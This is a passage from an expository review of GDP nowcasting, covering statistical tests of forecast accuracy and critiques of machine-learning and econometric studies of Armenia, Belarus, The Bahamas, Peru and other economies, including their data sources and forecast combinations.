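The correction matters less with 25 quarters. In *ForeComp*, Shin and Schor (2026) simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts. With 25 test points and forecasts one step ahead, the original test wrongly indicated a difference in accuracy in 5.8% to 7.3% of runs, and the corrected test in 4.0% to 5.4%. A popular variant that allows for persistence in the differences made this error more often than either, in 8% to 9% of runs.

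Missing a real difference is the bigger danger, so a result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equally accurate. Suppose a model's true RMSE is 10% below the benchmark's, the errors are normal and independent from quarter to quarter, and the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.9. With 26 test quarters, the corrected test would detect the gap only about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five would take about 150 quarters, or 37 years of nowcasts. In one of Shin and Schor's designs with 75 test points, no version of the test detected a real difference more than 13% of the time.

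Different versions of the test can also give different results. Shin and Schor compared American professional forecasters' nowcasts of output growth with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original statistic was 2.79 and the corrected one 2.76, both well above the threshold for significance. The difference was not significant at the 5% level in four alternative versions designed for short samples.

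*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, a retrospective on the Diebold-Mariano test, stresses that the test was meant to compare forecasts, not models. Even if a random forest's nowcasts clearly beat a bridge equation's, the result is evidence about those two sets of nowcasts and does not prove that the economy is nonlinear.

### Armenia and Belarus: 26 test quarters

The Eurasian Fund for Stabilization and Development, a regional lender whose members include Armenia and Belarus, published one of the few studies to run this test against a bridge equation. *GDP Nowcasting* (Tsukarev, Poghosyan and colleagues, 2025) used 91 quarters of data, from the second quarter of 2002 to the end of 2024, with 22 monthly indicators for Armenia and 20 for Belarus. The indicators covered production, retail trade, prices, foreign trade, money, credit and interest rates. Both countries have more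 data available than Kenya or Madagascar.

The researchers trained the models on the first 65 quarters and nowcast the other 26 one at a time, re-estimating after each. The benchmark was an average of bridge equations with one indicator each. The other models were MIDAS, a factor model and nine machine learning models. Two of the nine were neural networks, a multilayer perceptron (the basic kind) and a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier quarters.

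The table gives errors for GDP growth in percentage points. The DM columns compare each model's squared errors with the bridge benchmark's, and the paper reports these statistics without signs.

| Model | Armenia, RMSE | Armenia, mean absolute error | Armenia, DM | Belarus, RMSE | Belarus, mean absolute error | Belarus, DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge equations | 3.56 | 2.20 | | 2.34 | 2.02 | |
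| MIDAS | 3.38 | 2.15 | 0.42 | 2.12 | 1.74 | 0.81 |
| Factor model | 3.63 | 2.42 | 0.15 | 2.05 | 1.68 | 1.03 |
| Ridge | 3.44 | 2.28 | 0.37 | 1.97 | 1.54 | 1.21 |
| Lasso | 3.38 | 2.35 | 0.43 | 1.93 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Elastic net | 3.46 | 2.42 | 0.26 | 1.94 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Boosting | 3.52 | 2.13 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 1.68 |
| Bagged trees | 3.59 | 2.15 | 0.08 | 1.75 | 1.54 | 1.55 |
| Random forest | 3.41 | 2.12 | 0.08 | 1.66 | 1.47 | 1.66 |
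| Support vector machine | 3.45 | 2.53 | 0.22 | 1.44 | 1.43 | 1.96 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 3.45 | 2.57 | 0.28 | 2.09 | 1.69 | 1.04 |
| Recurrent network | 3.42 | 2.16 | 0.61 | 2.05 | 1.65 | 0.99 |

In Armenia, lasso and MIDAS tied for the lowest RMSE, 5% below the bridge benchmark, but no model's difference from the benchmark was close to statistically significant.

In Belarus, the support vector machine's RMSE was 38% below the benchmark's, with a test statistic of 1.96, exactly the normal threshold for significance at 5%. Tsukarev and colleagues mark the result as significant at that level. Their significance marks mostly follow the normal distribution, and they don't mention the small-sample correction. If 1.96 is the uncorrected figure, the correction reduces it to 1.96 × √(25/26) = 1.92, and the threshold for 26 quarters is 2.06. Even if 1.96 is already corrected, it is below that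 threshold.

The corrected statistic corresponds to a probability of about 7%, which is only slightly weaker evidence than a result at the usual 5% threshold. If this were the only comparison in the study, it would be decent evidence for the support vector machine.

### The best of 18 comparisons

The study compares a learner with the bridge benchmark on growth RMSE 18 times, nine for each country. As published, one comparison is significant at the 5% level. If no learner were really better or worse than the benchmark, we would expect 0.9 of the 18 to reach that level by chance. If the comparisons were also independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%.

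The comparisons are not independent, since the nine learners in each country face the same benchmark in the same quarters, and this probably lowers the true chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest safeguard. It divides the 5% by the number of comparisons and works whether or not they are independent. Here it would raise the threshold for the test statistic to about 3.3, which is strict for 26 quarters, but 1.92 is well below it.

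All 11 alternatives beat the bridge benchmark in Belarus, but they include MIDAS and the factor model, which aren't machine learning methods. The result may therefore reflect a weak benchmark more than strong machine learning. The benchmark is an equal average of 20 single-indicator equations, several of them for deposits, loans and interest rates, so it can easily understate the effect of the few indicators that matter. The study doesn't test a bridge equation with three or four chosen indicators. It also has no autoregression or constant-growth forecast, so its results don't show whether an average miss of two points in Belarus was good.

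In Belarus, boosting and the random forest had RMSEs about 20% below the factor model's and about 14% below lasso's, so the benchmark's weakness can't explain their advantage. Growth there seems to have swung less than in Armenia (the paper's chart stops at −5%, compared with −10% for Armenia), and a forest predicts a slump better when it resembles earlier ones. Tsukarev and colleagues did not test the differences in RMSE for significance.

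The support vector machine's RMSE of 1.44 and mean absolute error of 1.43 are hard to believe. The two measures are equal only if a model misses by the same amount every time, and normally distributed errors give an RMSE about 25% above the mean absolute error. These figures would mean that the model missed by roughly 1.4 points in almost every quarter, pandemic or not. At least one of them is probably wrong, and the support vector machine was the only single model to reach the 5% significance level for growth.

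Some of the test statistics look doubtful too. In Armenia, bagged trees and the random forest have the same statistic, 0.08, although their RMSEs are 3.59 and 3.41.

### Where the claims for lasso and recurrent networks come from

Tsukarev and colleagues conclude that lasso, support vector machines and recurrent networks differ significantly from conventional econometric models, but they tested them only against the bridge benchmark. Lasso and the recurrent network differed significantly from that benchmark only when nowcasting the GDP deflator, which measures the prices of everything an economy produces. For GDP growth, lasso's test statistics were 0.43 and 1.33, and the recurrent network's were 0.61 and 0.99.

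For the deflator, the recurrent network had the lowest RMSE in both countries, with test statistics of 2.67 in Armenia and 2.44 in Belarus. Both would be significant after the small-sample correction, whereas lasso's 2.06 and 1.95 would not. As published, six of the 18 deflator comparisons are significant at the 5% level. Three would be after correction, which is still more than chance would usually produce.

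So the machine learning models probably beat this bridge benchmark at nowcasting prices. But MIDAS cut the Armenian deflator error from 2.95 to 2.29, about 90% of lasso's improvement, so most of the gain did not require machine learning.

### Why averaging forecasts can help

The study's largest gains for Armenia come from combining the models. Suppose two forecasts have the same mean squared error, σ², and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The mean squared error of their average is

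σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2.

If two equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging them gives an RMSE 13% lower than either forecast's, because one forecast's overestimate often offsets the other's underestimate. With a correlation of 0.9, the RMSE is only 2.5% lower. For N such forecasts with pairwise error correlation ρ, the average's mean squared error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/N times that of a single forecast, so adding more models can't remove the error they share.

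Equal weights can hurt if one forecast is much better. For two forecasts with errors e₁ and e₂, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, give the best weight on the second as

δ = [E(e₁²) − E(e₁e₂)] / [E(e₁²) + E(e₂²) − 2E(e₁e₂)],

where E is the long-run average. If the RMSEs are 2 and 3 and the correlation is 0.5, then E(e₁e₂) = 3 and δ = (4 − 3)/(4 + 9 − 6) = 1/7. The best combination has an RMSE of 1.96, slightly better than the first forecast alone. Equal weights give 2.18, which is worse. At a correlation of two thirds, the best weight on the second forecast is zero.

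Tsukarev and colleagues tried four sets of weights. The relative RMSEs below are against the bridge benchmark.

| Weights | Armenia, RMSE | Relative | Belarus, RMSE | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.32 | 0.93 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Inverse of squared error | 3.22 | 0.91 | 1.70 | 0.73 |
| Inverse of error rank | 3.10 | 0.87 | 1.69 | 0.72 |
| Regression | 2.55 | 0.72 | 1.55 | 0.66 |

If the equal-weight averages include all 12 models, the RMSEs imply an average correlation between the models' errors of about 0.9 in Armenia and 0.8 in Belarus. The models, from bridge equations to neural networks, mostly made the same errors in the same quarters, which makes the drop to 2.55 with regression weights surprising.

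### Which quarters set the regression weights?

Regression weights come from regressing actual growth on the models' forecasts, here without a constant or a requirement that the weights sum to one. Tsukarev and colleagues do not state which quarters they used to estimate the weights. If they used the 26 test quarters, the combination was tested on the same data that set its weights.

The Armenian figures look as if the weights were fitted to the same 26 quarters used to test them. Even if equal weights were the best possible, fitting 12 weights to those quarters would lower the expected RMSE from 3.32 to 2.44 (a factor of √(14/26), or 0.73) through overfitting alone. Fitting weights on only the nine learners would lower it to 2.68. The published 2.55 is between the two. If the weights came from 26 earlier quarters instead, the estimation-error formula gives an expected RMSE of about 4.6,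 which is 39% above its minimum.

The Belarus figures suggest the opposite. A least-squares combination fitted to the test quarters can't have a higher RMSE in those quarters than any forecast it includes, because it could give that forecast a weight of one and the others zero. Yet the combination's RMSE is 1.55 and the support vector machine's is 1.44. Either the weights were fitted to other quarters, the combination left out the support vector machine, or the reported 1.44 is too low. An error in that figure would also explain why it oddly matches the model's mean absolute error, but this is a guess.

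The paper marks the regression-weighted gains in both countries as significant at the 5% level, but the 0.72 for Armenia can't be used as evidence until someone establishes where the weights came from. The error-based weights have the same potential flaw as the weighted average in the Madagascar study. Equal weights need no fitting, so their results, 0.93 and 0.75, are the ones to rely on. In Belarus, the equal-weighted average was less accurate than boosting, the random forest or the support vector machine alone, which contradicts the paper's claim that combining improves on the individual methods.

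### How one quarter can decide a ranking

Suppose model A misses by 1 point in each of 25 quarters and by 10 points in a crisis quarter, while model B misses by 1.2 points in each of the 25 and by 8 in the crisis. Model A's RMSE is √[(25 × 1 + 100)/26] = 2.19 and model B's is √[(25 × 1.44 + 64)/26] = 1.96. Model B's RMSE is 11% lower even though its error was larger in 25 of the 26 quarters. Model A has the lower mean absolute error, 1.35 against 1.46.

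Armenia's results show the same reversal. Ridge, lasso, elastic net, the support vector machine and the multilayer perceptron all had a lower RMSE than the bridge benchmark but a higher mean absolute error. Their lower RMSE must come from smaller misses in a few very bad quarters. A single quarter in which the benchmark missed by 10 points and lasso by 8.2 would account for the whole gap between the benchmark's RMSE of 3.56 and lasso's 3.38.

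The Diebold-Mariano test gives some protection against this. If two models are equally accurate in every quarter but one, the corrected statistic is exactly 1, however large the gap in that quarter, because a bigger gap raises the standard deviation as fast as the average. If the lead comes from k equally large gaps, the statistic is

√[k(P − 1)/(P − k)].

One crisis quarter can put a model at the top of an RMSE table, but it can't make the lead statistically significant. With 26 quarters, it takes at least four such quarters to pass the 5% threshold.

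*Nowcasting with Mixed Frequency Data Using Gaussian Processes* (2024) found that the gap between results for the full test period and for the years before Covid came essentially from the pandemic quarters, so many of the differences were not statistically significant. During the pandemic, new monthly data moved the linear model's predictions sharply because it extrapolates past patterns in a straight line. The same data hardly moved the nonparametric models' predictions.

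A model's accuracy in one crisis also doesn't reliably predict its accuracy in the next. According to *Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting* (2024), a study of China, machine-learning models predicted turning points less accurately in 2020–2022 than in 2008–2010, even though they had more variables to train on by then. Expert forecasters clearly outperformed them during the pandemic.

### The IMF study's pandemic table

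Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn reported separate errors for the 12 quarters from 2020 to 2022. They found that the three-pass filter did best in China, MIDAS in France and elastic net in Türkiye, while neither traditional models nor machine learning beat the ARIMA benchmark in India, Mauritius and Vietnam. They suggest that the first three countries had more good indicators and long enough series.

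The table gives RMSEs in percentage points, first for the full test period and then for 2020–2022.

| Country | ARIMA benchmark | Bridge | Dynamic factor model | Elastic net | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6, then 5 | 2, then 3 | 1, then 4 | 2, then 4 | 3, then 5 |
| France | 6, then 5 | 2, then 4 | 2, then 3 | 2, then 4 | 4, then 6 |
| India | 8, then 4 | 3, then 10 | 2, then 10 | 4, then 6 | 7, then 10 |
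| Mauritius | 8, then 1 | 6, then 13 | 8, then 7 | 6, then 6 | 9, then 10 |
| Türkiye | 5, then 2 | 2, then 8 | 2, then 6 | 1, then 2 | 4, then 5 |
| Vietnam | 3, then 1 | 1, then 4 | 2, then 3 | 1, then 2 | 2, then 3 |

In all six countries, the ARIMA benchmark's error is lower in the pandemic than over the full period. This is very odd because ARIMA uses only past growth and could not have predicted a lockdown. For Mauritius, an error of 1 point in the pandemic and 8 points overall would require an error of at least 10 points in the 13 quieter quarters. The pandemic row would make sense if it covered those 13 quarters by mistake, but nothing in the paper confirms that. Until someone explains the row, the finding that no model beat the benchmark in India, Mauritius and Vietnam has no reliable basis, and neither does the explanation about indicators and sample length.

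Some of the other columns can't be right either. Because 12 of the 25 test quarters fall in the pandemic, a model's RMSE over the full period must be at least √(12/25), or 0.69, times its pandemic RMSE. India's bridge equation has a pandemic RMSE of 10 points, which implies at least 6.6 points over the full period even after allowing for rounding, but the published figure is 3. The bridge equation's figures also conflict this way for Mauritius, Türkiye and Vietnam, as do the dynamic factor model's for China, India and Türkiye. None of the 11 learners' figures conflict this way.

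This weakens the study's best-known result. The bridge equation and the dynamic factor model outperformed the other models on the full-period figures, which conflict with the pandemic table. If the pandemic figures are correct, the bridge equation's error in India was about as large as the random forest's 7 points. The researchers chose the variables for the traditional models by hand, so they may have used different versions of those models for the two tables, but they do not say so.

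The comparison between elastic net and the random forest is more reliable because neither model has conflicting figures. Elastic net had the lower pandemic error in all six countries, which fits the argument that a linear model can predict a record slump from the indicators and a random forest can't.

### Leaving the pandemic out, or keeping it in

There are reasonable grounds for leaving out the pandemic quarters. Lockdowns closed businesses by order, so the usual links between indicators and output broke down, and even forecasters with plenty of data struggled. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York temporarily stopped publishing its nowcast. A central bank choosing a model for the next ten years may not care which one came closest in the second quarter of 2020. A few very large errors also inflate the standard deviation in the Diebold-Mariano test, which hides smaller, steadier differences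 between models.

The argument for keeping the pandemic quarters is that central banks most need nowcasts in a crisis. In calm quarters, last quarter's growth is a fair guess, so a sophisticated model adds little. Dropping the pandemic would also remove much of the evidence on nonlinear methods, which their supporters recommend especially for turning points. And a researcher who decides which quarters to drop after seeing the errors can determine which model wins, even without meaning to.

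Siliverstovs (2021), in *The Bewildering Effects of COVID-19 and Other Recessions on Forecast Accuracy Measurements*, recommends judging models separately in recessions and expansions. Siliverstovs argues that the pandemic errors are too large to ignore, so researchers should disclose how much they affect the overall figures. Attolico did this for Singapore, reporting separate errors for the periods before, during and after the pandemic. The overall errors alone would not have shown that lasso was more accurate than ridge outside 2020.

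Reporting results separately seems the right default, but it leaves fewer test quarters in each group. With only four recession quarters, the corrected test statistic must reach 3.18 to be significant at the 5% level. Studies would therefore help readers most by publishing every model's error in every quarter, which takes a single page for 26 quarters and 12 models. Readers could then run the test themselves, leave out any quarters they distrust, and add data from the next recession.

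## Whether more data helps more than a different algorithm

In the Madagascar study, an ordinary regression on ten indicators accounted for about 90% of the improvement over an autoregression, and eight machine-learning methods together added the rest. Results like this have led some nowcasters to argue that a country short of data should look for more data before a better algorithm. They have tried more frequent measures of GDP, GDP figures from other countries, and new indicators such as satellite images.

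Testing whether more data helps more than a different algorithm takes two comparisons, one that changes only the data and one that changes only the algorithm. Many studies change both at once, for example by comparing a random forest that uses mobile-payment data with a small regression that doesn't.

### Night lights, searches and payments

Satellites record the light from towns, ports and hotels every night, and researchers can use the readings long before GDP is published. Fotopoulou, Maduako and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting Economic Growth with Machine Learning and Satellite Data*, added night lights to a random forest and report that its estimates of quarterly GDP growth became significantly more accurate than those from traditional indicators alone. The algorithm appears to have stayed the same, which is the right design for this question. They do not give the size of the gain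 in their summary, and a bridge equation might have gained as much from night lights.

Maduako, Rijal and Sanchez Rodelgo (2025), in *Satellite Data for Nowcasting*, report a similar improvement for Cambodia. They combined traditional indicators with measures of night lights, nitrogen dioxide (a pollutant from engines and power plants) and vegetation. The vegetation measures should be useful in a farming economy because night lights don't capture crop growth.

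The gain from adding data probably depends on what data a country already has. Saboin, Guerrero and Mazzocca (2026), in *Nowcasting Real GDP Growth in The Bahamas*, describe earlier work in which two of them added data on night lights and Google searches to ordinary economic series for five South American countries. The new data helped most where official data were scarcest.

Saboin and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Bolivar on Bolivia, where official GDP takes about six months to appear. Bolivar used machine learning on standard indicators and satellite images to produce estimates after two months that were more accurate than those from traditional time-series models. Both the data and the algorithm differed from the benchmark's, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain in accuracy. The four months saved depend on indicators that arrive early, which a bridge equation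 could also use.

The best-known African study has the same problem of changing the data and the algorithm at once. For *Impact of COVID-19* (2021), Buell, Chen and colleagues collected more than 300 series for the largest economies in sub-Saharan Africa, including ship movements, searches for local words for money and work, and Kenyan mobile and card payments. The benchmark was a least-squares regression on ten other series, such as the oil price, share prices and business surveys. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points from five-fold cross-validation.

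| Model | Data | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Ten regional series | 2.97 | 2.71 | 2.79 |
| Elastic net | Expanded dataset | 1.44 | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| Random forest | Expanded dataset | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.10 |

Only the last two rows hold the data fixed. In Nigeria and South Africa, replacing elastic net with a random forest made almost no difference, while in Kenya it cut the error by 43%. The much larger drop between the first two rows combines new data with a penalty, and a regression on ten series with about 28 training quarters needed the penalty. (Buell and colleagues also shuffled the quarters, which flatters every model of year-on-year growth.)

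The researchers' main evidence that the new data helps is a ranking of the variables each model relied on most. In Kenya's random forest, 14 of the top 20 were mobile or card payments, but about ten would have made the top 20 by chance, because payments made up 24 of the 47 series the researchers started with. A high rank also shows only that the forest used a series. If payments move with imports and cheque transactions, a forest without payments could do almost as well.

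Buell and colleagues also tested the three-pass regression filter against a simple model of past growth, which is a fairer benchmark. In Kenya, a filter with four shipping series, inflation and a bond yield had an RMSE of 0.21 points, compared with 0.47 for past growth alone. The filter was less accurate than past growth in Uganda (1.27 against 1.14) and much less accurate in Ghana (0.97 against 0.55). The test periods had only four to seven quarters, all in the calm years before the pandemic, when it was hard to improve on predictions from past growth.

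### The price of a short history

New indicators often have short histories, and most regressions need every indicator to cover the same quarters. Buell and colleagues' South African inventory data begin in 1960, but their shipping data only in 2015. A forecaster who adds shipping to a least-squares regression has to drop every quarter before 2015.

If a bridge equation has five indicators and 60 quarters of data, the estimation-error formula implies that a sixth indicator with a full history is worth adding if it has a correlation of only 0.14 with the part of growth the first five leave unexplained.

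If the sixth indicator has only 20 quarters of data, adding it changes the equation's expected squared error from σ² × 59/54 to σ₁² × 19/13, where σ₁² is the unexplained variance with the new indicator included. This lowers the error only if σ₁² is at least 25% lower than σ². The correlation would have to be at least 0.50, which is true of few indicators.

A dynamic factor model can avoid cutting the sample because the Kalman filter skips missing values. It can keep 60 quarters of data for the old indicators and use the new one from the date it starts. The model still has to estimate the new indicator's sensitivity to the factor from the short period, but monthly data give it 60 observations instead of 20 quarterly ones.

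The objection is also weakening with time. The daily night-light data that Saboin and colleagues use begin in 2012, so by the end of 2025 they covered 56 quarters, nearly as many as Kenya's GDP growth series.

### Why a quarter is hard to see from space

Satellite readings contain measurement error, and it matters more over short periods. Suppose the amount of light tracks output except for an error with a standard deviation of 3%, independent from one quarter's reading to the next. Output growth varies by 1.5 percentage points from quarter to quarter, also independently. Growth in light over h quarters then has a variance of

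2.25h + 18,

where 2.25h comes from output and 18 from the errors in the first and last readings (2 × 3²). Output accounts for 11% of the variation over one quarter, 33% over a year and 83% over ten years. Night lights can therefore be a good measure of which countries grew over a decade and a weak one of what happened last quarter.

In this example, light growth over one quarter has a correlation of 0.33 with GDP growth, similar to that of electricity in Kenya. Such an indicator may be worth including, especially if it is available six weeks before the electricity data, but no algorithm can make it precise. Averaging the readings from 90 nights removes errors that change from night to night, but not errors that last for weeks, such as the effects of a cloudy season.

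Measuring the right places also helps. Because The Bahamas depends largely on tourism, Saboin and colleagues measured light at 198 hotels, seven airports, 16 ports and shipyards, and nine shopping and leisure sites, rather than using the total light from the islands.

### The Bahamas: 1,858 nowcasts at a time

Most forecasters choose one model. Saboin and colleagues ran nearly every combination they could and kept the whole distribution of results. Their dataset had more than 300 variables, including 140 series on tourist arrivals. The target was growth over the previous quarter at an annual rate. They built the distribution in four steps:

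1. An automatic search ranked the variables by how much each added to an explanation of GDP growth. It produced groups of five to 100 variables, and the researchers kept 28 groups that did better than the full dataset.
2. For each group, they varied the treatment of the data. They used the variables directly or reduced them to three or five principal components, changed the number of past months, and in some versions added past GDP growth.
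3. They ran these versions through 11 estimators, including least squares, lasso, a dynamic factor model, random forests and a recurrent neural network. They repeated this for five dates, from two months before the quarter's end to two months after it.
4. For each date, this gave 1,858 nowcasts of the same quarter. They dropped those from models with an above-median RMSE and averaged the rest, giving more weight to models with a lower RMSE.

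The spread of the surviving nowcasts shows a central bank roughly how much the estimate depends on modelling choices. It is a poor guide to total uncertainty because the models all use the same data and will often have similar errors.

Saboin and colleagues report an average RMSE of 0.72 points for the surviving models, compared with 1.01 for a "human-designed" benchmark. The benchmark applies the same kinds of estimator to 17 indicators they chose by judgement, including tax revenue, private credit, construction permits, electricity, tourist arrivals and the oil price.

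The comparison favors the automatic models. The figure of 0.72 excludes the half of them with the larger errors in the test quarters, while 1.01 averages all of the benchmark's estimators. The benchmark's ten published errors range from 0.54 to 1.77, and the lowest five average 0.67, slightly below 0.72. On this evidence, 17 indicators that economists chose did about as well as thousands of automatic combinations.

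Nor does the result show that unusual data help, because the human set already included a night-light measure and an index of Google searches.

The study's detailed results are more useful for separating the effect of more data from that of a different algorithm. The table gives RMSEs, averaged over the five dates, for models that exclude past GDP growth.

| Indicators | Least squares | Random forest | Boosting |
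|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2.67 | 0.73 | 1.30 |
| 52 | 2.10 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 92 | 1.72 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 92, reduced to three components | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Adding indicators reduced every estimator's error, and cut that of boosting by 60%. The choice of algorithm mattered even more. With 92 indicators, the random forest's error was 67% below that of least squares.

Most of that second gap arises because least squares has to estimate several hundred coefficients from fewer than 30 quarters of training data, since each of the 92 indicators enters as several monthly columns. When three components replace those columns, the forest's lead falls to 11%. Saboin and colleagues also found that some linear models got worse as more of the quarter's data arrived. Earlier in the quarter, they had filled in missing values with each variable's average, which limited the errors from unstable coefficients.

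The value of extra data therefore depends on the algorithm. A country that adds 50 indicators to an unpenalised regression may gain nothing. But there is little reason to trust the exact percentages, because the test period covered only nine quarters, starting in the second quarter of 2022, and those quarters may also have influenced the choice of the 28 groups.

### Monthly GDP is worth less than three times as much

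Peru measures GDP every month. Both recent machine-learning studies of Peru nowcast monthly GDP growth, which gives them three times as many observations as a quarterly series would.

Three times as many observations do not mean three times as much information. Suppose one indicator has the same linear relationship with GDP growth every month, with independent errors of variance s². Let v be the variance of the monthly indicator and v_q the variance of its quarterly average. With n months of data, the variance of the least-squares slope is

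s²/(n·v) with monthly data, and (s²/3) / [(n/3)·v_q] = s²/(n·v_q) with quarterly data.

Averaging leaves a third as many observations but also cuts the error variance to a third. These two effects cancel, leaving only the ratio v/v_q, which depends on how much the indicator moves within a quarter.

| Correlation between neighbouring months | Gain from monthly data (v/v_q) | 60 quarters become worth |
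|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 180 quarters |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 98 quarters |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 66 quarters |

The correlation is assumed to fade at a constant rate over longer gaps. Year-on-year growth rates are usually smooth, so the last row is the most relevant to them. Monthly changes are more erratic, so they gain more. Monthly GDP also has three times as many data points for each slump as quarterly GDP, but the number of slumps is the same, so a random forest learns little more about the next one.

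Monthly GDP also allows a longer test. Tenorio and Perez (2024), in *Monthly GDP nowcasting with Machine Learning and Unstructured Data*, trained their models on 80 months and tested them on 105, from September 2014 to May 2023. They used 91 predictors, 38 of them "unstructured" series such as Google searches for "visa" or "El Niño". They compared these models with an autoregression and three versions of a dynamic factor model.

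| Model | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Autoregression | 2.55 |
| Factor model, structured data only | 1.05 |
| Factor model, all 91 predictors | 0.93 |
| Factor model, 19 selected predictors | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.45 |
| Lasso | 0.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.17 |

The two middle comparisons hold the algorithm fixed. Adding search data cut the factor model's error by 11%, and keeping only the 19 most useful predictors cut it by another 23%. But the researchers seem to have chosen those 19 using data up to 2023, so the second figure is probably too high.

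The reported errors imply that changing the algorithm helped far more than adding data, but they are hard to accept. Boosting's error was 82% below that of the factor model with the same predictors, yet the paper's abstract puts the reduction at only 20% to 25%. The list of structured predictors also begins with GDP itself. If that means GDP for the same month, the machine-learning models had the answer among their inputs, and lasso could use it much more directly than a factor model could. An RMSE of 0.17 in a period that includes the pandemic would be remarkable for any genuine nowcast.

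### Peru again: building GDP from its sectors

*Nowcasting Peru's GDP with Machine Learning Methods* (Flores, Gonzaga and colleagues, 2025) reports more believable errors. It uses more than 170 predictors and 12 learners, and leaves out March 2020 to December 2021. That leaves 59 months of training data before the first nowcast, slightly fewer observations than Kenya has quarters of data. The test period is the 32 months from January 2022 to August 2024. The only benchmark is a dynamic factor model.

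They nowcast GDP in two ways. The direct method predicts total growth. The sector method predicts growth in services, commerce, agriculture and two kinds of industry, then adds up the sectors. For construction, mining and fishing, it uses actual figures, which come out before total GDP. For utilities, it uses electricity production. The next table gives RMSEs in percentage points. "Learners" means the average of the 12 learners' nowcasts. Non-primary GDP leaves out activities such as farming, fishing and mining.

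| Target | Model | Direct | From sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total GDP | Factor model | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| Total GDP | Learners | 1.10 | 0.63 |
| Non-primary GDP | Factor model | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Non-primary GDP | Learners | 0.92 | 0.73 |

For total GDP, switching the factor model from the direct method to the sector method cut its error by 33%. Keeping the direct method but replacing the factor model with machine learning cut the error by only 12%. For non-primary GDP, the sector method cut both models' errors by about a fifth, while switching to machine learning made the nowcasts slightly worse.

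Flores and colleagues publish every month's nowcast, so readers can run the Diebold-Mariano test on them. For total GDP, with the small-sample correction, the results are:

| Change | Held fixed | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Direct to sectors | Factor model | 2.3 |
| Direct to sectors | Learners | 3.3 |
| Factor model to learners | Direct method | 1.0 |
| Factor model to learners | Sector method | 2.4 |

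With 32 months of data, the test statistic's 5% threshold is 2.04. Both switches to sectors pass, and so does the switch to machine learning once the models use sectors. The Bonferroni correction for four comparisons raises the threshold to about 2.65, and only the learners' gain from using sectors still passes. The last two rows also don't hold the data perfectly fixed, because the factor model's series begin in 2006 and the learners' series begin in 2015.

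The sector method's gain comes partly from new data, namely the histories of the separate sectors. It also comes from taking each sector's weight in GDP from the national accounts. The direct models already had fishing and mining output among their predictors, but they had to estimate how much each contributes to GDP from only 59 months of data.

A bridge equation could use the same arithmetic, which requires no extra data collection where a statistics office already publishes GDP by sector. The method does not always help. In Rwanda, forecasting agriculture separately was less accurate than nowcasting total GDP directly. The method probably works best where some sectors are volatile and their output is known early, as with fishing and mining in Peru.

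### Borrowing quarters from other countries

A country with 40 quarters of data can also learn from its neighbours. In a pooled regression with country effects,

gᵢₜ = aᵢ + b·xᵢₜ + eᵢₜ,

each country i has its own intercept aᵢ, so average growth can differ, but all countries share the slope b. Ten countries with 40 quarters each provide 400 observations for 11 coefficients.

The risk is that the shared slope is wrong for the country in question. Suppose the true slopes vary across N countries with a standard deviation of τ, and a slope estimated from one country's data has a standard error of s. If the countries' errors are independent, the expected squared error of the pooled slope for a typical country is

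(1 − 1/N)τ² + s²/N,

compared with s² for the country's own estimate. Pooling is better whenever τ is smaller than s, however many countries there are. With s = 0.3 and ten countries, a τ of 0.2 halves the squared error, from 0.09 to 0.045. A τ of 0.4 raises it to 0.153.

Short series make s large, which strengthens the case for pooling. The forecaster can also shrink each country's slope towards the shared one, much as ridge shrinks coefficients towards zero. When N is large, the best weight on the country's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + s²), which is 31% in the first example.

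Pooling data across countries works badly when an indicator's relationship to GDP differs between them. A rise in the oil price helps Nigeria's exporters and hurts Kenya's importers, so a shared slope near zero would be wrong for both. Ten countries also provide less information than ten independent samples, because some shocks hit all of them at once.

Panel nowcasting extends the idea to countries with no quarterly GDP figures. The forecaster estimates the relationship in countries that have quarterly figures and applies it to those that don't. Akbal and three colleagues proposed a version in a 2023 IMF paper. The forecaster has to assume that the relationship also holds in the country being nowcast, which has no quarterly figures to check it against.

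### A global model with no local indicators

Akbal and Giannone's dynamic factor model covers 196 economies and uses only GDP growth, with no other domestic indicators. They reason that countries without quarterly GDP send more than 96% of their exports to countries with more frequent figures, so a slump in those markets should show up in the exporters' GDP.

The model explains each country's growth by a global factor, a factor for its region, one for its income group, and others for activities such as tourism or fuel exports. The rest is specific to the country. To use annual figures, it treats growth for the year as the average of the four quarters' year-on-year rates:

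annual growth ≈ ¼ (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄).

The Kalman filter then estimates the four missing quarters so that they fit both the annual figure and the movements in other countries.

This can work better when more of a country's growth is shared. The table shows the share of variance that all the factors together explain and the implied RMSE relative to always predicting average growth, √(1 − share).

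| Region | Variance explained | Implied relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 98% | 0.14 |
| Latin America | 78% | 0.47 |
| Asia | 43% | 0.75 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 39% | 0.78 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 29% | 0.84 |

(For sub-Saharan Africa, the paper gives 43% for the global and regional factors alone, which should not exceed the figure for all the factors.) These shares measure how well the model fits the data it was estimated on, so errors in new quarters would be larger. Many of the countries that need the method are in the two regions where it is weakest.

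Akbal and Giannone tested the model as if Kenya and Saudi Arabia had continued to publish only annual GDP after 2010. Its quarterly estimates followed the real figures closely. But the model was given each year's annual growth, which a nowcaster doesn't have in the middle of the year. That figure fixed the average of the four quarters, leaving only the pattern within the year to estimate.

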